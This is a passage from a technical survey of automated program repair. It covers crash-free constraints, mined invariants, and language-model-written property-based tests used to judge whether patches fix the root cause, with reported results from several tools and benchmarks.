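SymDefFix, Nazir and Pinzger's variant of ExtractFix, can satisfy a crash-free constraint in much the same way as the clamp. Their example program copies ten bytes into a five-byte buffer. The generated patch adds the buffer size as a limit in the loop condition, so the copy stops after five bytes and the program drops the rest. A later line prints the buffer as text, which in C means reading until a zero byte. The shortened copy may not contain one, so the patch may leave a faulty read even though it meets the constraint for the write that crashed.

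Nazir and Pinzger built SymDefFix because ExtractFix needs a test that triggers the bug and considers only the path that test takes. SymDefFix uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of concrete values and collects the conditions under which it takes each path. SymDefFix can therefore find a memory error without a crashing test and look for several paths to it. When they presented it, SymDefFix still used only one of these paths to choose where to put the patch.

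In *SoK*, a survey of vulnerability repair, Li, Shezan and colleagues (2025) ran ExtractFix on two overlapping sets of real C and C++ vulnerabilities, 48 distinct ones in all. It repaired 21 of 30 in the set assembled for its own evaluation, but 16 of 43 in the other. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 repaired 14 and 15 respectively. When the repair involved code outside the vulnerable function, ExtractFix succeeded in 10 of 23 cases and GPT-4 in 5. When everything needed was inside one function, each succeeded in 8 of 15. This fits the idea that carrying a condition through the program helps most when the cause is far from the crash, though the samples are small and the model is old.

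One of these vulnerabilities was in LibTIFF, an image file library, which shifted a number by an amount taken from the file without checking that amount against the JPEG standard's 16-bit limit. ExtractFix computed a suitable constraint from the program. GPT-4 and the other learning-based tools missed the limit, but GPT-4 repaired the bug correctly once Li and colleagues included the limit in the prompt.

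### When a language model carries the constraint back

Symbolic tools are slow on large programs, so one alternative is to have a language model do the backward step. *Better Debugging* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this works for crashes in which an app calls the Android framework incorrectly and the framework throws an exception. Yan, Huang and colleagues built their tool, CrashTracker, to explain crashes to developers, and did not use its constraints to judge repairs.

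The model first derives the condition for avoiding the exception from the method that throws it. For example, if the method throws when its second parameter is −1, the condition is that this parameter must not be −1. The model then moves up the chain of calls and rewrites the condition for each caller, where the same value may have another name or be the first parameter instead of the second. It stops at the framework method that the app called, because the app's developer can act on the condition there.

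Using a GPT-4 model from late 2023, CrashTracker extracted 224 of 225 constraints correctly, but only 140 of 225 were correct after propagation. Chains averaged 4.76 steps, and Yan and colleagues counted a chain as correct only if every constraint along it was correct. A success rate of about 90% per step would produce this result if all steps were equally hard and errors were independent. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, but errors still accumulate. At 98% per step, about one chain in eleven would be wrong.

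Of the 85 failures, 51 involved a wrong condition on a method's return value. In 24 others, the model constrained a parameter unrelated to the crash or omitted a related one, and in the remaining 10 the constraint had the right variables but the wrong condition. These errors remained even though CrashTracker compares each constraint with the source code and with a separate analysis of how values flow, and queries the model again if they disagree. These checks can detect an irrelevant variable but not a misplaced boundary, and CrashTracker's sample report appears to contain a misplaced boundary. The Android method throws an exception when a reference count is zero or less, but the report's constraint is that the count must be at least zero, so a count of zero satisfies the constraint and still causes a crash.

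The way a constraint is written also affects whether a model understands it. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a constraint from ExtractFix for a bug in GNU software, where an unsigned subtraction wrapped around as in the packet example. The constraint contained a nested double negation, `Not (Eq false (Eq ... initial_read))`, and GPT-4 took it to mean the opposite and concluded that the faulty code already satisfied it. Liu and colleagues now translate constraints into sentences such as "Variable start should be less than variable initial_read" before giving them to the model.

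### Inferring the expected state at each breakpoint

VulDebugger, a tool built by Liu and colleagues, gives the model a debugger instead of carrying the constraint back formally. The debugger can pause the program at a chosen line and show the values of its variables. At each stop, VulDebugger prompts the model to infer from the crash-free constraint what the state should be and to compare this with the actual state.

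In one LibTIFF bug, the program crashed when it divided by `horizSubSampling`, which was zero, so the constraint was that this variable must not be zero. The model found no assignment to the variable in the crashing function, so it stopped the program in the calling function, where the value was already zero. It was also zero one call further back, in `main`, where the program sets the variable, and the model placed the repair there. A guard just before the division would also have prevented the crash, but the program would already have run with an invalid setting. The condition stays the same all the way back to `main` because the functions only pass the value on, whereas the subtraction in the packet example changes the condition.

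VulDebugger, using GPT-4o, stopped the crash in 30 of 50 vulnerabilities from real C projects. When Liu and colleagues removed the crash-free constraint and the prompts to infer expected states, it stopped 22. Constraints helped it repair 11 vulnerabilities that the reduced version could not, but it failed on 3 that the reduced version repaired. Sometimes the compiler had optimised away the variable named in the constraint, so the debugger could not read it, and the model stopped or tried something else. The sample includes only vulnerabilities for which a constraint could be extracted, so the benefit for crashes in general is probably smaller.

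Reading the state at a breakpoint can mislead. In another LibTIFF bug, the faulty line ran several times and crashed on a later pass. The model stopped at the first pass, read unexpected values, and wrongly diagnosed a pointer that had not been set properly. The developers fixed the bug by changing a comparison from `count >= 4` to `count > 4`. An assertion would have run on every pass and failed on the one that crashed.

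### Invariants mined from executions

Internal conditions can also come from a program's past runs. Daikon, a widely used tool, records the values of variables when a program enters and leaves its methods. It compares them with 311 templates, such as "x is at least y" or "these two lists have the same length", and reports those that fit. *Invalidator* (Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues, 2023) calls the results *likely invariants* because they hold for the recorded runs but perhaps not for others. If all recorded packets had lengths between 10 and 60, Daikon could report 10 ≤ `hdr` ≤ 60, which a valid packet of length 5 would violate.

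The repair tool VulnFix reduces this problem. Li and colleagues explain that it records the program's state at the vulnerable location, both in harmless runs and in runs that trigger the vulnerability, and changes some recorded states directly to obtain more examples. Daikon then generates candidate invariants that separate the two groups, and a solver checks and refines them. In the packet example, runs with `hdr` = 10 and `hdr` = 100 would show only that the upper limit lies somewhere between those values. Setting `hdr` directly to 68 and 69 would locate the limit without constructing a packet for each value. VulnFix repaired 13 of 30 vulnerabilities in ExtractFix's set and 20 of 43 in the other, so neither tool was better on both.

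Invalidator, by Le-Cong and colleagues, uses mined invariants to assess patches produced by repair tools. It needs the buggy program, the patched program and a correct version written by the developers. It treats the invariants that the buggy and correct versions share on the tests that passed before the repair as behaviour to keep. It treats the invariants that hold in the buggy version but not in the correct one on the tests that failed as signs of the bug. Invalidator rejects a patch if the patched program lacks any invariant to keep or still shows any sign of the bug.

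The main example in the Invalidator paper is Math-84, a bug in a Java mathematics library. A method improves an estimate step by step and could loop forever. The developers' repair ends the loop once the algorithm has converged. A patch by the tool Kali returns after the first step, which removes the endless loop by abandoning the algorithm. Daikon inferred that the counter `iterations` is larger when the method returns than when it starts in both the buggy and the correct version. For Kali's patch, it inferred that the counter increases by exactly one. Invalidator rejected the patch because the two invariants are not equivalent.

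An ordinary assertion that `iterations` has grown would accept Kali's patch, because an increase of exactly one is still an increase. Invalidator caught the patch only because it compares lists of invariants, and a stronger invariant had replaced the expected one. This comparison can also reject a correct patch that behaves more regularly than the developers' version. A check based on the diagnosis would test the actual requirement, that the method return only if it has found a better estimate or has converged. Kali's patch fails this check whenever it returns without doing either.

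Le-Cong and colleagues tested Invalidator on 139 patches from older repair tools. It rejected 86 of 109 wrong patches and 3 of 30 correct ones. Many of these rejections came from a trained classifier that compares the text of the patched code with that of the buggy and correct versions. Invariants alone rejected 56 wrong patches and 2 correct ones. The signs of the bug exposed 42 wrong patches and the missing invariants exposed 24, with some overlap. A simpler rule that rejects any patch whose invariants differ from the correct version's caught 59 wrong patches but also rejected 7 correct ones.

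Checks placed only in the changed methods can miss wrong patches, because a wrong patch often shows its effect in a method that the changed code calls. In the experiment, Invalidator caught 35% of the wrong patches when it used invariants only from the methods that the developers had changed, and 51% when it used invariants from all methods that the tests executed.

Invalidator needs a correct version of the program, which limits it mostly to research, since a developer who already has one rarely needs another patch. Le-Cong and colleagues suggest using it for regressions, where the version before the breaking change can serve as the reference. Mining invariants is also slow, and they allowed up to five hours per patch. A diagnosis can partly replace the reference because it identifies the wrong behaviour, but none of these figures measure how well invariants would perform with a diagnosis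 alone.

### Whether a violated constraint marks the cause

A language model can also write constraints directly from the source code and the bug report. Some describe structure, such as the order of keys in a search tree. Others give a range, like 4 ≤ `hdr` ≤ 68, or relate two values, like `start` < `initial_read`. If a constraint fails in the buggy run, the failure may show the root cause or a later consequence of it, or the model may have written the constraint incorrectly.

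Passing runs expose many mistaken constraints. Suppose a model claims that `hdr` must be a multiple of 4. A packet with `hdr` = 2 violates this, but so does a harmless packet of length 10. A useful constraint fails when the bug occurs and holds otherwise, and the same property defines the infection conditions that AutoCodeSherpa generates. This check depends on varied tests, because the mistaken constraint would go undetected if all the harmless packets had lengths divisible by 4.

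However, comparing runs cannot separate cause from consequence, because 4 ≤ `hdr` ≤ 68 and `len` ≤ 64 are both false for `hdr` = 2 and both true for a harmless packet. The order helps, since the condition on `hdr` fails first. A programmer can also intervene in the failing run. Setting `len` to 64 just before the copy prevents the crash, but the program still processes a packet that it should have rejected. Rejecting the packet at the header check, where the cause lies, prevents both the bad value of `len` and the crash.

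An agent that has identified the right condition still has to run it as a check. VulDebugger's expected states exist only as text in the model's conversation. To validate a patch, VulDebugger recompiles the program, repeats the original exploit, and accepts the patch if the crash is gone. In the packet example, a model could write that `hdr` must be at least 4, produce the clamp anyway, and pass this validation.

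Liu and colleagues judged 19 of VulDebugger's 30 successful repairs equivalent to the developers' patches. The other 11 stopped the crash but used different logic, and some of these may be correct alternatives. In two cases, though, the model had identified both the wrong root cause and the wrong place for the repair, and its patch still counted as a success. Compiling the inferred condition into an assertion and running the patched program on more inputs would have tested such patches more thoroughly, provided that the condition was right.

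## How well language models write property-based tests

An agent that has worked out what a correct program must do still has to turn that into a test that runs. Several research groups have measured how well language models do this, but not for tests that start from a diagnosis. They gave the model a library's documentation, its source code or the statement of a programming task, and the model had to find out which rules the program should obey and where it might break them. An agent with a diagnosis already knows which inputs trigger the bug, so it should make fewer mistakes in choosing inputs, but it can misjudge the correct result just as easily. AutoCodeSherpa comes closer to starting from a diagnosis, because its agents write properties from bug reports.

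A model can get three parts of a property-based test wrong. In a test of a sorting function, the *property* may be too weak, for example requiring only that the output is in order, which a function that always returns an empty list satisfies. It may also be too strong, for example requiring each element to be larger than the one before, which is false for a correctly sorted `[2, 2]`. The *generator* may produce only lists without repeated elements, so the test can't catch a function that drops duplicates. The *oracle*, the code that judges each output, may compute the expected list by calling the same faulty function, so the expected and actual lists always match. The overly strong property leads to false rejections, while the other mistakes in this example lead to false acceptances.

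### Valid, sound and strong tests

An early study set the criteria that later work still uses. Vikram, Sunshine and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro the documentation of 40 functions from ten Python libraries. The prompt that worked best had two steps. The model listed up to five properties of the function's output, then wrote a test for each. Vikram and colleagues judged the tests on three points:

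- A test is *valid* if it runs 1,000 times without any error other than a failed assertion. One test of Python's `timedelta`, which represents a length of time, was invalid because its generator drew numbers of days too large for the type to hold.
- A test is *sound* if it also never fails an assertion in those runs. A test of NumPy's `cumsum`, which computes running totals, was unsound because it always required the output to have the same shape as the input. Unless the caller names an axis, the function turns a table into a single row, as its documentation explains.
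- *Property coverage* measures strength. GPT-4 extracted five properties per function from the documentation and wrote faulty versions that violate each one, for instance a `cumsum` that returns its totals in reverse order. A property counts as covered if a valid and sound test fails on at least one of these faulty versions.

With the two-step prompt, 42% of GPT-4's 733 tests were valid and sound, compared with 31% for Claude 3 Opus and 16% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4's tests covered 20.5% of the 200 documented properties. These models are long out of date, so the results are now useful mainly as a starting point.

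The soundness criterion is based on the assumption that the existing library is correct, which is reasonable for mature functions. It doesn't apply to a fix property, because a fix property has to fail on the unrepaired program.

The kind of error that Vikram and colleagues found does carry over. People who checked 219 assertions by hand judged 79% sound, and many of the rest failed only in rare cases. One test of Python's calendar functions assumed that a date's year in the ISO week calendar is either the ordinary year or the following one, but 1 January 2021 belongs to week 53 of 2020. If the generator seldom draws the first days of January, this test may accept a correct patch on one run and reject it on another.

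### Telling a bug from a mistaken expectation

The models in that study got no feedback from running their tests. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that runs its tests and responds to the results. The agent is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Opus 4.1 with a long prompt. It reads a module and the code that calls it, proposes properties that the documentation or code explicitly supports, and writes Hypothesis tests. When a test fails, the agent checks whether the function should accept the failing input and whether the code is really meant to guarantee the property. If either check fails, it revises the test. Otherwise it writes a bug report.

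Maaz and colleagues ran the agent on 933 modules from 100 Python packages and received 984 bug reports, at $5.56 per report. They had Claude score the reports, then reviewed by hand a random sample of 50 from the top 80%. They judged 56% of the sample to be valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. Under a stricter scoring scheme, 21 reports received full marks, and 18 of those were valid.

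In discussing the false reports, Maaz and colleagues stress that the property itself can be wrong, because the agent can't always tell a bug from an intentional design. For example, the agent tested the seemingly safe property that the `easter` function in the dateutil library always returns a Sunday, and reported a bug when it didn't. The maintainers explained that the function can return dates in the old Julian calendar, and that this was intended. People find the distinction hard too. Before the two reviewers discussed their disagreements, their agreement score (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

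The 56% is a share of the failures that the agent had judged to be real, not of all tests. Most functions in a popular library work, so even a small share of mistaken tests can produce many of the failures. If 2 tests in 100 hit a real bug and another 2 have a wrong expectation, half of all failures are false alarms even though 98 tests are fine. When a test written for a diagnosed bug fails on the original program, a false alarm is much less likely because that program is known to be wrong. This advantage disappears when the test runs on a candidate repair, which may well be correct.

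### Generators that miss the bug

In real code, nobody knows how many bugs an agent overlooked. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *PBT-Bench* by planting 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, spread over 100 problems. They chose bugs that the library's own tests don't catch and that random inputs rarely trigger. An agent receives the faulty library and its documentation, but no description of any bug. It is credited with a bug if one of its test functions fails on the faulty library and passes after the benchmark removes that bug alone. An unsound test doesn't count, because it still fails after the removal.

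Eight models tried every problem three times with a prompt that told them to write Hypothesis tests covering the whole documentation. Their *recall*, the share of bugs found, ranged from 42.1% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 83.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 reached 81.2%, which was not significantly different from Sonnet's result. Opus's recall fell as the triggers grew more complicated, from 88% for bugs with a single condition on the input to 76% for those that require a sequence of calls. Recall on ordinary bugs is probably higher, because Jing and colleagues had discarded problems on which both Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1 found every bug in a single attempt.

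Opus 4.8's recall depended heavily on its instructions. When the prompt asked only for a test that fails, recall was 39.3%. The model wrote a median of two test functions per problem and usually stopped after exposing one bug. Telling it to use Hypothesis and to cover the specification instead of looking for one bug raised recall to about 81%. Adding a list of typical properties, such as "decoding an encoded value returns the original", helped weaker models but made almost no difference to Opus 4.8.

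Jing and colleagues also sorted 160 missed bugs under each of the two prompts by cause, covering the eight original models but not Opus 4.8.

| Why the tests missed the bug | Part at fault | Prompt asking for a failing test | Prompt asking for property tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| `assume` discards the triggering inputs | generator | 0% | 31% |
| The generator's range excludes or rarely reaches them | generator | 0% | 31% |
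| The test uses a few fixed inputs that don't trigger the bug | inputs | 32% | 0% |
| The expected result is wrong | oracle | 59% | 21% |
| The faulty library supplies the expected result | oracle | 8% | 14% |

The generator is the weak point in these property tests. The most common mistake is to exclude the inputs that trigger the bug, which can look like good practice. In one case, the bug affected duplicate values, and Sonnet 4.6 had written `assume(val1 != val2)`, which discards those inputs. In another, DeepSeek V3.2 generated text without the control characters that triggered the bug. A program sorted the failures by fixed rules, so the percentages are approximate.

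A diagnosis should help most with these mistakes because it specifies the inputs that trigger the bug. If the generator still misses those inputs, the fix property passes on the unrepaired program, which reveals the mistake. Running the test on the unrepaired program doesn't reveal a wrong expected value, because the test fails there just as a good test would.

A broad reading of the documentation can overlook a simple case. In bidict, a library for two-way dictionaries, a bug made `update` replace the existing contents when it was called with another two-way dictionary, instead of merging the two. About 70% of random inputs trigger the bug once a test makes that call, but the models' tests almost never made it. A bug report would have given the models the missing call.

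### Properties that a wrong program satisfies

Few of the failures counted in PBT-Bench are weak properties, partly because its bugs already evade easy checks. Weak properties are the main focus of PROBE, a test-writing system that Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Superficial Tests*. (An October 2026 benchmark of the same name is unrelated.) PROBE's developers argue that models readily write tests that run but check little, such as a test that the result is a list.

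Let S be the set of input and output pairs that a correct program can produce, and A the set that a test accepts. The test is sound if S lies entirely within A, and it is strong if A contains little else. Each added property removes some pairs from A. Sorting, for example, means that the output is in order and has the same elements as the input. A test that checks only the order accepts a function that returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the length of the list, and one that checks only the elements accepts a function that reverses the list.

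PROBE looks for such gaps after a test passes on the real function. One agent tries to write a *counter-implementation*, a wrong version of the function that also passes the test. If it succeeds, a second agent has to strengthen the property so that the wrong version fails, and the search starts again. The method relies on the fact that finding one wrong program that passes is usually easier than writing down everything a right program must do.

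The fix property for the binary search tree shows why this matters for repairs. It required that `delete` not crash, that it remove the key and that the remaining keys be in order. The following counter-implementation passes:

```python
def delete(node, key):
    return None        # throws the whole tree away
```

An empty tree doesn't contain the deleted key, and its keys are trivially in order. One stronger assertion replaces both of the old ones and rejects the cheat:

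```python
assert remaining == sorted(k for k in keys if k != target)
```

A counter-implementation of this kind is much the same as a symptom-only repair, and an agent can write one without a correct version of the program. However, PROBE tested the method only on existing functions, not on repairs.

To measure the tests' strength, Li and colleagues ran them on 695 planted faults in 82 functions from four Python libraries. Tests written by Qwen3-80B alone caught 68.2% of the faults, and PROBE with the same model caught 78.0%. With GPT-5, PROBE raised the share from 70.5% to 76.7%. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 caught 70.8%. Without the counter-implementations, PROBE's share fell by 7.5 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the model. These results cover only functions for which every tool produced a test that passed on the original code, which probably excludes the hardest functions.

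In one example, Li and colleagues took a function that labels the first and last items of a sequence and changed it to label every item as last. A test written by a model working alone checked that the first item was labelled "first" and that the output had the right length, and it accepted the faulty version. PROBE's test counted both kinds of label and required a total of two, which the faulty version exceeds for any sequence of two or more items.

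Tests that catch more faults can also be wrong more often. Three doctoral students reviewed 20 tests from each of four tools and accepted a test only if it ran and every property in it was correct. They accepted all 20 from Claude Code, 19 from PROBE, 14 from GPT-5 with retrieved project code and 13 from DeepSeek-V3.2, but Claude Code's tests caught fewer faults than PROBE's. PROBE's one mistake involved a function in the mathematics library SymPy that is documented as returning "<" if a < b. PROBE interpreted the sign in its ordinary sense, but the function compares how fast expressions grow, in broad classes, and treats x² and x³ as equal.

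Li and colleagues also ran PROBE on 21 projects, including Python's standard library, and reported 56 issues. Developers confirmed 45 of them as previously unknown bugs and fixed 32. For five of the confirmed issues, they changed the documentation instead of the code. The researchers had reviewed every report by hand and submitted only clear errors, so the confirmation rate of 45 out of 56 reflects their screening as well as the tool's accuracy.

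### Compilers, databases and other large programs

All these studies tested Python functions, which a test can call directly. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten larger programs, including the compilers GCC and Clang, the database PostgreSQL and the remote login software OpenSSH. Their input is often text in a formal language, such as a database query or a C program. The generator has to produce valid text, and the oracle has to take its meaning into account.

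Naziri and colleagues compared Vikram's two-step prompt with Maaz's agent, using Claude Opus 5 and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash with each, and ran the resulting tests for half an hour per program. In a sample of 30 distinct failures from the agent's Opus 5 tests, 9 (30%) were real violations, compared with 4 of 30 (13%) for the two-step prompt. The samples are too small to establish a difference between the two methods, but in both, most failures were caused by a fault in the test, not the program. Some of these tests required behavior the documentation doesn't specify. The 30% isn't comparable with the 56% that Maaz and colleagues reported, which covers only failures the agent had already judged to be bugs.

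In a separate bug hunt, a model discarded suspected false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced each remaining case before reporting it. They filed 180 reports. Of these, 44 were duplicates of bugs that other people had reported after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have learned them from those reports. Of the other 136, developers have confirmed 65 (and fixed 23 of them) and rejected three, and the rest await an answer. Only 24 of the 180 reports were for crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The rest were for wrong results, which a test that checks only for crashes would miss.

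The agent's sources of expected results are also useful for checking repairs. In a sample of 500 of its tests, 78% checked a property stated in the documentation. About 54% of the tests checked a condition on a single outcome. Another 41% compared two runs or two implementations, which avoids having to work out the right answer. For example, a scheduled job marked `@weekly` must run at the same times as one marked `0 0 * * 0`, because the manual defines them as equivalent. When a diagnosis describes only the wrong behaviour, a comparison like this may supply the expected result.

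Otherwise the oracle can become a substantial program. To test cronie, a job scheduler, the agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the manual page and compared the model's predicted times with cronie's. The test exposed a bug in `cronnext`, the part of cronie that lists when jobs are due. When a job was set to run every second day of the week, counting from Sunday, the list also included a Monday. But any line of such a model can contain a mistake that makes the test wrong, so someone who relies on the model has to review it like any other code.

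Two details in these tests could let a bad repair pass. A PostgreSQL test uses the line `assume(r.ok)` to discard every query that the server rejects. This keeps invalid queries out, but if a patch turned a wrong answer into an error message, the test would discard that query too and pass. In PyTorch, the agent found that the `ifftshift` function failed when there was nothing to rearrange. It mentioned the failure in its report, but its final test no longer generated such calls. An agent that edits a test until it passes can remove the only input that would expose a bad repair.

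### Models testing model-written code

A coding agent often writes both the program and its tests. *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, by Holloway, Wang and colleagues, examines this on MBPP+ and HumanEval, two collections of short Python tasks. Its method, X-PBT, runs model-written property tests on programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 that already pass the unit tests. Of these programs, 2.8% to 15.3% failed at least one property test. On MBPP+, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that had also passed a hidden set of tests failed a property.

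Models might write lenient tests for their own code, or unusually harsh ones for other models' code. Holloway and colleagues therefore rotated the model that wrote the tests, and found that such a bias did not explain the failure rates. This is encouraging for an agent that has to test its own patch, but it doesn't show that two models make independent errors. Both may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, and then the test won't catch the mistake.

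In these experiments, a property can fail even when the program is correct. A manual audit found that 26% of the failures exposed bugs in the benchmarks' own reference solutions. A developer's patch used as the standard for correct behaviour can also contain bugs.

Violated properties can also guide the next attempt. In Property-Generated Solver, a 2025 system by He and colleagues, one model writes a program and another writes properties from the task description. If the program violates a property, the first model receives the failure and revises the code. According to Maaz and colleagues, this worked better than the same kind of loop with ordinary example tests. A wrong property is more harmful in such a loop than in a final check, because the model may rewrite correct code to satisfy it.

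### Relying on one property for one bug

SpecMind, a 2026 system in which models write postconditions from natural language, judges a postcondition by whether it holds on the correct version of a program and fails on the buggy one. PBT-Bench applies essentially the same rule. Someone repairing a program can check only for failure on the buggy version, because the correct version doesn't exist yet.

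That half reveals more for some kinds of mistakes than for others. The table shows four possible tests for the tree bug, in which deleting certain nodes crashes the program. The symptom-only repair catches the exception and returns the tree unchanged.

| Test | Unrepaired program | Correct repair | Symptom-only repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares all remaining keys with the expected ones | fail | pass | fail |
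| Same comparison, but the generator never meets the bug condition | pass | pass | pass |
| Checks only that nothing crashes | fail | pass | pass |
| Requires the tree to become shorter | fail | fail | fail |

Running the tests on the unrepaired program exposes only the one with the bad generator, because the others all fail there, as a good fix property should. The full SpecMind rule would also eliminate the last test, which is wrong because removing a key often leaves a tree's height unchanged. But it would keep the test that checks only for crashes, even though the symptom-only repair passes it.

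PROBE's rates for Qwen3-80B, 95% valid tests and 78% of planted faults caught, give a rough idea of how well property tests would filter out wrong patches. Suppose 100 bugs each have one patch that passes the existing tests, and 30 of these patches are wrong, close to the share in the SWE-Proof audit. Suppose also that an invalid property test rejects every correct patch, and that wrong patches are as easy to catch as planted faults. One property per bug would then reject about 23 wrong patches and 3 or 4 correct ones. About 7 of the 73 accepted patches would be wrong, so the share of wrong patches would fall from 30% to 9%.

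At the rates for GPT-5 with retrieved code (70% of tests valid, 73% of faults caught), the check would reject about 22 wrong patches and 21 correct ones. A rejected patch would be about as likely to be correct as wrong, even though the tests catch nearly as many faults as PROBE's. Each validity rate is based on only 20 tests. The assumption about wrong patches is also generous, because these patches have already passed the project's tests, which many planted faults would fail. The check would therefore probably accept more wrong patches than estimated.

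Writing more properties helps prevent false acceptances. In PBT-Bench, Sonnet 4.6's property tests found 87% of the bugs in at least two of three runs, and adding the tests it wrote under the open-ended prompt raised this to 95%. But each extra property can also cause a false rejection. If each property has a 95% chance of being sound and the errors are independent, a set of five has only a 77% chance of being entirely sound. An agent that treats every failure as proof of a bad patch would then discard or distort correct repairs for nearly one bug in four. Checking the shrunken counterexample first is safer, because deciding whether the result for one small input is correct is much easier than judging a claim about all inputs.

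## Property tests written from issue reports, used to filter patches

A bug report usually describes one or two failing inputs and often omits the correct result. AutoCodeSherpa's agents use such a report and the buggy code to write a property-based test and conditions on the program's internal state. Kang and colleagues ran these tests on another agent's patches and counted how many wrong patches the tests rejected. This seems to be the closest any published experiment has come to measuring how well an executable diagnosis works for judging repairs.

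### Three conditions and a SymPy bug

AutoCodeSherpa describes a bug with a triple {I} P {O} that holds for the buggy program P. The *input condition* I describes the inputs that trigger the bug, and the *output condition* O describes the visible fault. AutoCodeSherpa also uses *infection conditions*, each of which describes the program's state at a particular line. If C₁ is the part of the program that runs before that line, an infection condition F must satisfy both {I} C₁ {F} and {¬I} C₁ {¬F}, so F is true at that line in buggy runs and false in all others.

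Kang and colleagues illustrate these with a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy lets users define a symbolic function and supply code that computes its value. Suppose f squares a number and g doubles it. The call `f(g(2)).evalf()` should return 16, but SymPy returned the expression `f(g(2))` unchanged. The faulty line is in a method called `_eval_evalf`:

```python
return Float(self._imp_(*self.args), prec)
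```

This line passes the unevaluated expression `g(2)` to f's code instead of the number 4. The result is another expression, which `Float` can't convert to a number, so `Float` raises an exception. The surrounding code catches the exception and stops the evaluation, and the user gets the original expression back. A correct repair evaluates the argument first.

A Hypothesis test for this bug could look like this:

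```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st
from sympy.utilities.lambdify import implemented_function

f = implemented_function("f", lambda x: x**2)
g = implemented_function("g", lambda x: 2*x)

@given(st.integers(1, 1000))                                  # I
def test_composition(x):
    result = f(g(x)).evalf()
    assert result.is_Float and abs(result - 4*x**2) < 1e-9    # fails if O holds
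```

O is the opposite of the assertion, so the test should fail for every x on the buggy program and pass on a repaired one.

AutoCodeSherpa also produced infection conditions for two lines of `_eval_evalf`. Both are true when a function's argument is itself a function. Neither refers to squaring or doubling, so they also cover the bug for other pairs of functions.

### Generalising from the report, then narrowing

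AutoCodeSherpa writes the test in three steps. In the first, *generalisation*, a model lists several inputs that should trigger the bug, each with its actual and expected result. For SymPy, the list included `f(g(2))`, which should give 16, and `g(f(2))`, which should give 8. Some of these examples may be wrong, but they help the model generalise beyond the case in the report.

In the second step, *symbolisation*, an agent turns the examples into a property-based test. It can read files, run commands and try out drafts. AutoCodeSherpa runs the finished test on the buggy program and, at this stage, requires only one input to trigger the expected failure. If none does, the agent tries again.

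Part of the third step, *refinement*, is excluding inputs that fail for a reason unrelated to the bug. In the SymPy test, a generator that also produced text would cause errors that have nothing to do with nested functions. AutoCodeSherpa shows the agent the failing inputs and their exceptions, and the agent compares them with the issue. If any are irrelevant, it rewrites the test to exclude them.

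Other inputs satisfy I, but the buggy program handles them correctly. The agent then narrows I by adding an `assume` line or changing the generator, and AutoCodeSherpa reruns the test. This continues until every generated input fails.

The agent could also make these inputs fail by weakening O so that more results count as faulty. Kang and colleagues avoid this because the test might then reject a correct program. For the zero-counting function from the beginning, suppose I covers all non-empty arrays. The array `[4, 6, 0]` satisfies I, but the buggy function returns 1, which is correct. If O were weakened to cover this case, 1 would count as a wrong answer, and the test would reject every correct repair. Narrowing I to arrays that begin with zero solves the problem.

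Refinement doesn't widen an I that is too narrow, because every generated input already fails. It also misses a wrong expected value, unless the issue makes the correct result clear and the agent notices the error when it compares the failures with the issue.

To write infection conditions, AutoCodeSherpa first finds functions that may contain the bug, using the search component of AutoCodeRover, an earlier repair agent. A model proposes lines in these functions, and AutoCodeSherpa keeps those that every generated input reaches. The model then writes a condition for each remaining line. A condition is too strong if it is false in any of the buggy runs, and too weak if it is true in any test unrelated to the bug. The model has up to five attempts to correct a condition that is too strong or too weak.

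### Accuracy of the conditions

Kang and colleagues ran AutoCodeSherpa with GPT-5-mini on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, and it produced a test for 433 of them. The input condition was correct in 85.7% of these tests and the output condition in 79.0%. Both were correct in 318 tests (73.4% of the tests and 64% of all issues). Output conditions were the hardest to get right, because some issues describe only the wrong behaviour.

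AutoCodeSherpa also wrote 1,001 infection conditions for 289 issues. Of these, 798 (79.7%) were true in all of the developers' tests that reproduce the bug and false in all of their regression tests. It found no infection condition for a third of the issues that had a property-based test. Django was especially difficult because its deeply nested objects can hide small differences between a correct and a faulty state.

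Refinement accounts for much of the accuracy. Kang and colleagues compared the first test that each model proposed with the one that AutoCodeSherpa finally kept:

| | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First tests | 477 | 462 |
| Correct at first | 246 (51.6%) | 181 (39.2%) |
| Wrong tests that refinement corrected | 83 | 76 |
| Correct tests that refinement spoiled | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong tests discarded | 35 | 125 |
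| Correct tests discarded | 9 | 42 |
| Final tests | 433 | 295 |
| Correct at the end | 318 (73.4%) | 213 (72.2%) |

With GPT-5-mini, most of the gain in the share of correct tests came from rewriting tests. Discarding tests without correcting any would have raised that share only to about 55%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the final share was almost the same, but AutoCodeSherpa had to discard over a third of the tests, which left many more issues without a test.

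These figures are weak evidence of how strict the tests are. Kang and colleagues counted a test as correct if it failed on the buggy program and passed on the developers' repaired version, and examined the remaining tests by hand. A test that checks only for a crash can meet this standard.

### How many wrong patches the tests rejected

The patches came from SpecRover, a repair agent that reviews its own work. *SpecRover* (Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury, 2024) explains that one of its agents writes a single test that reproduces the issue. A reviewer agent runs this test before and after the patch, then uses the results and the issue to decide whether the patch and the test are correct. In one case, a function in the scikit-learn library tried to convert text to numbers in two places, and the first patch fixed only one of them. The test still failed, and the reviewer's feedback led to a complete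 repair.

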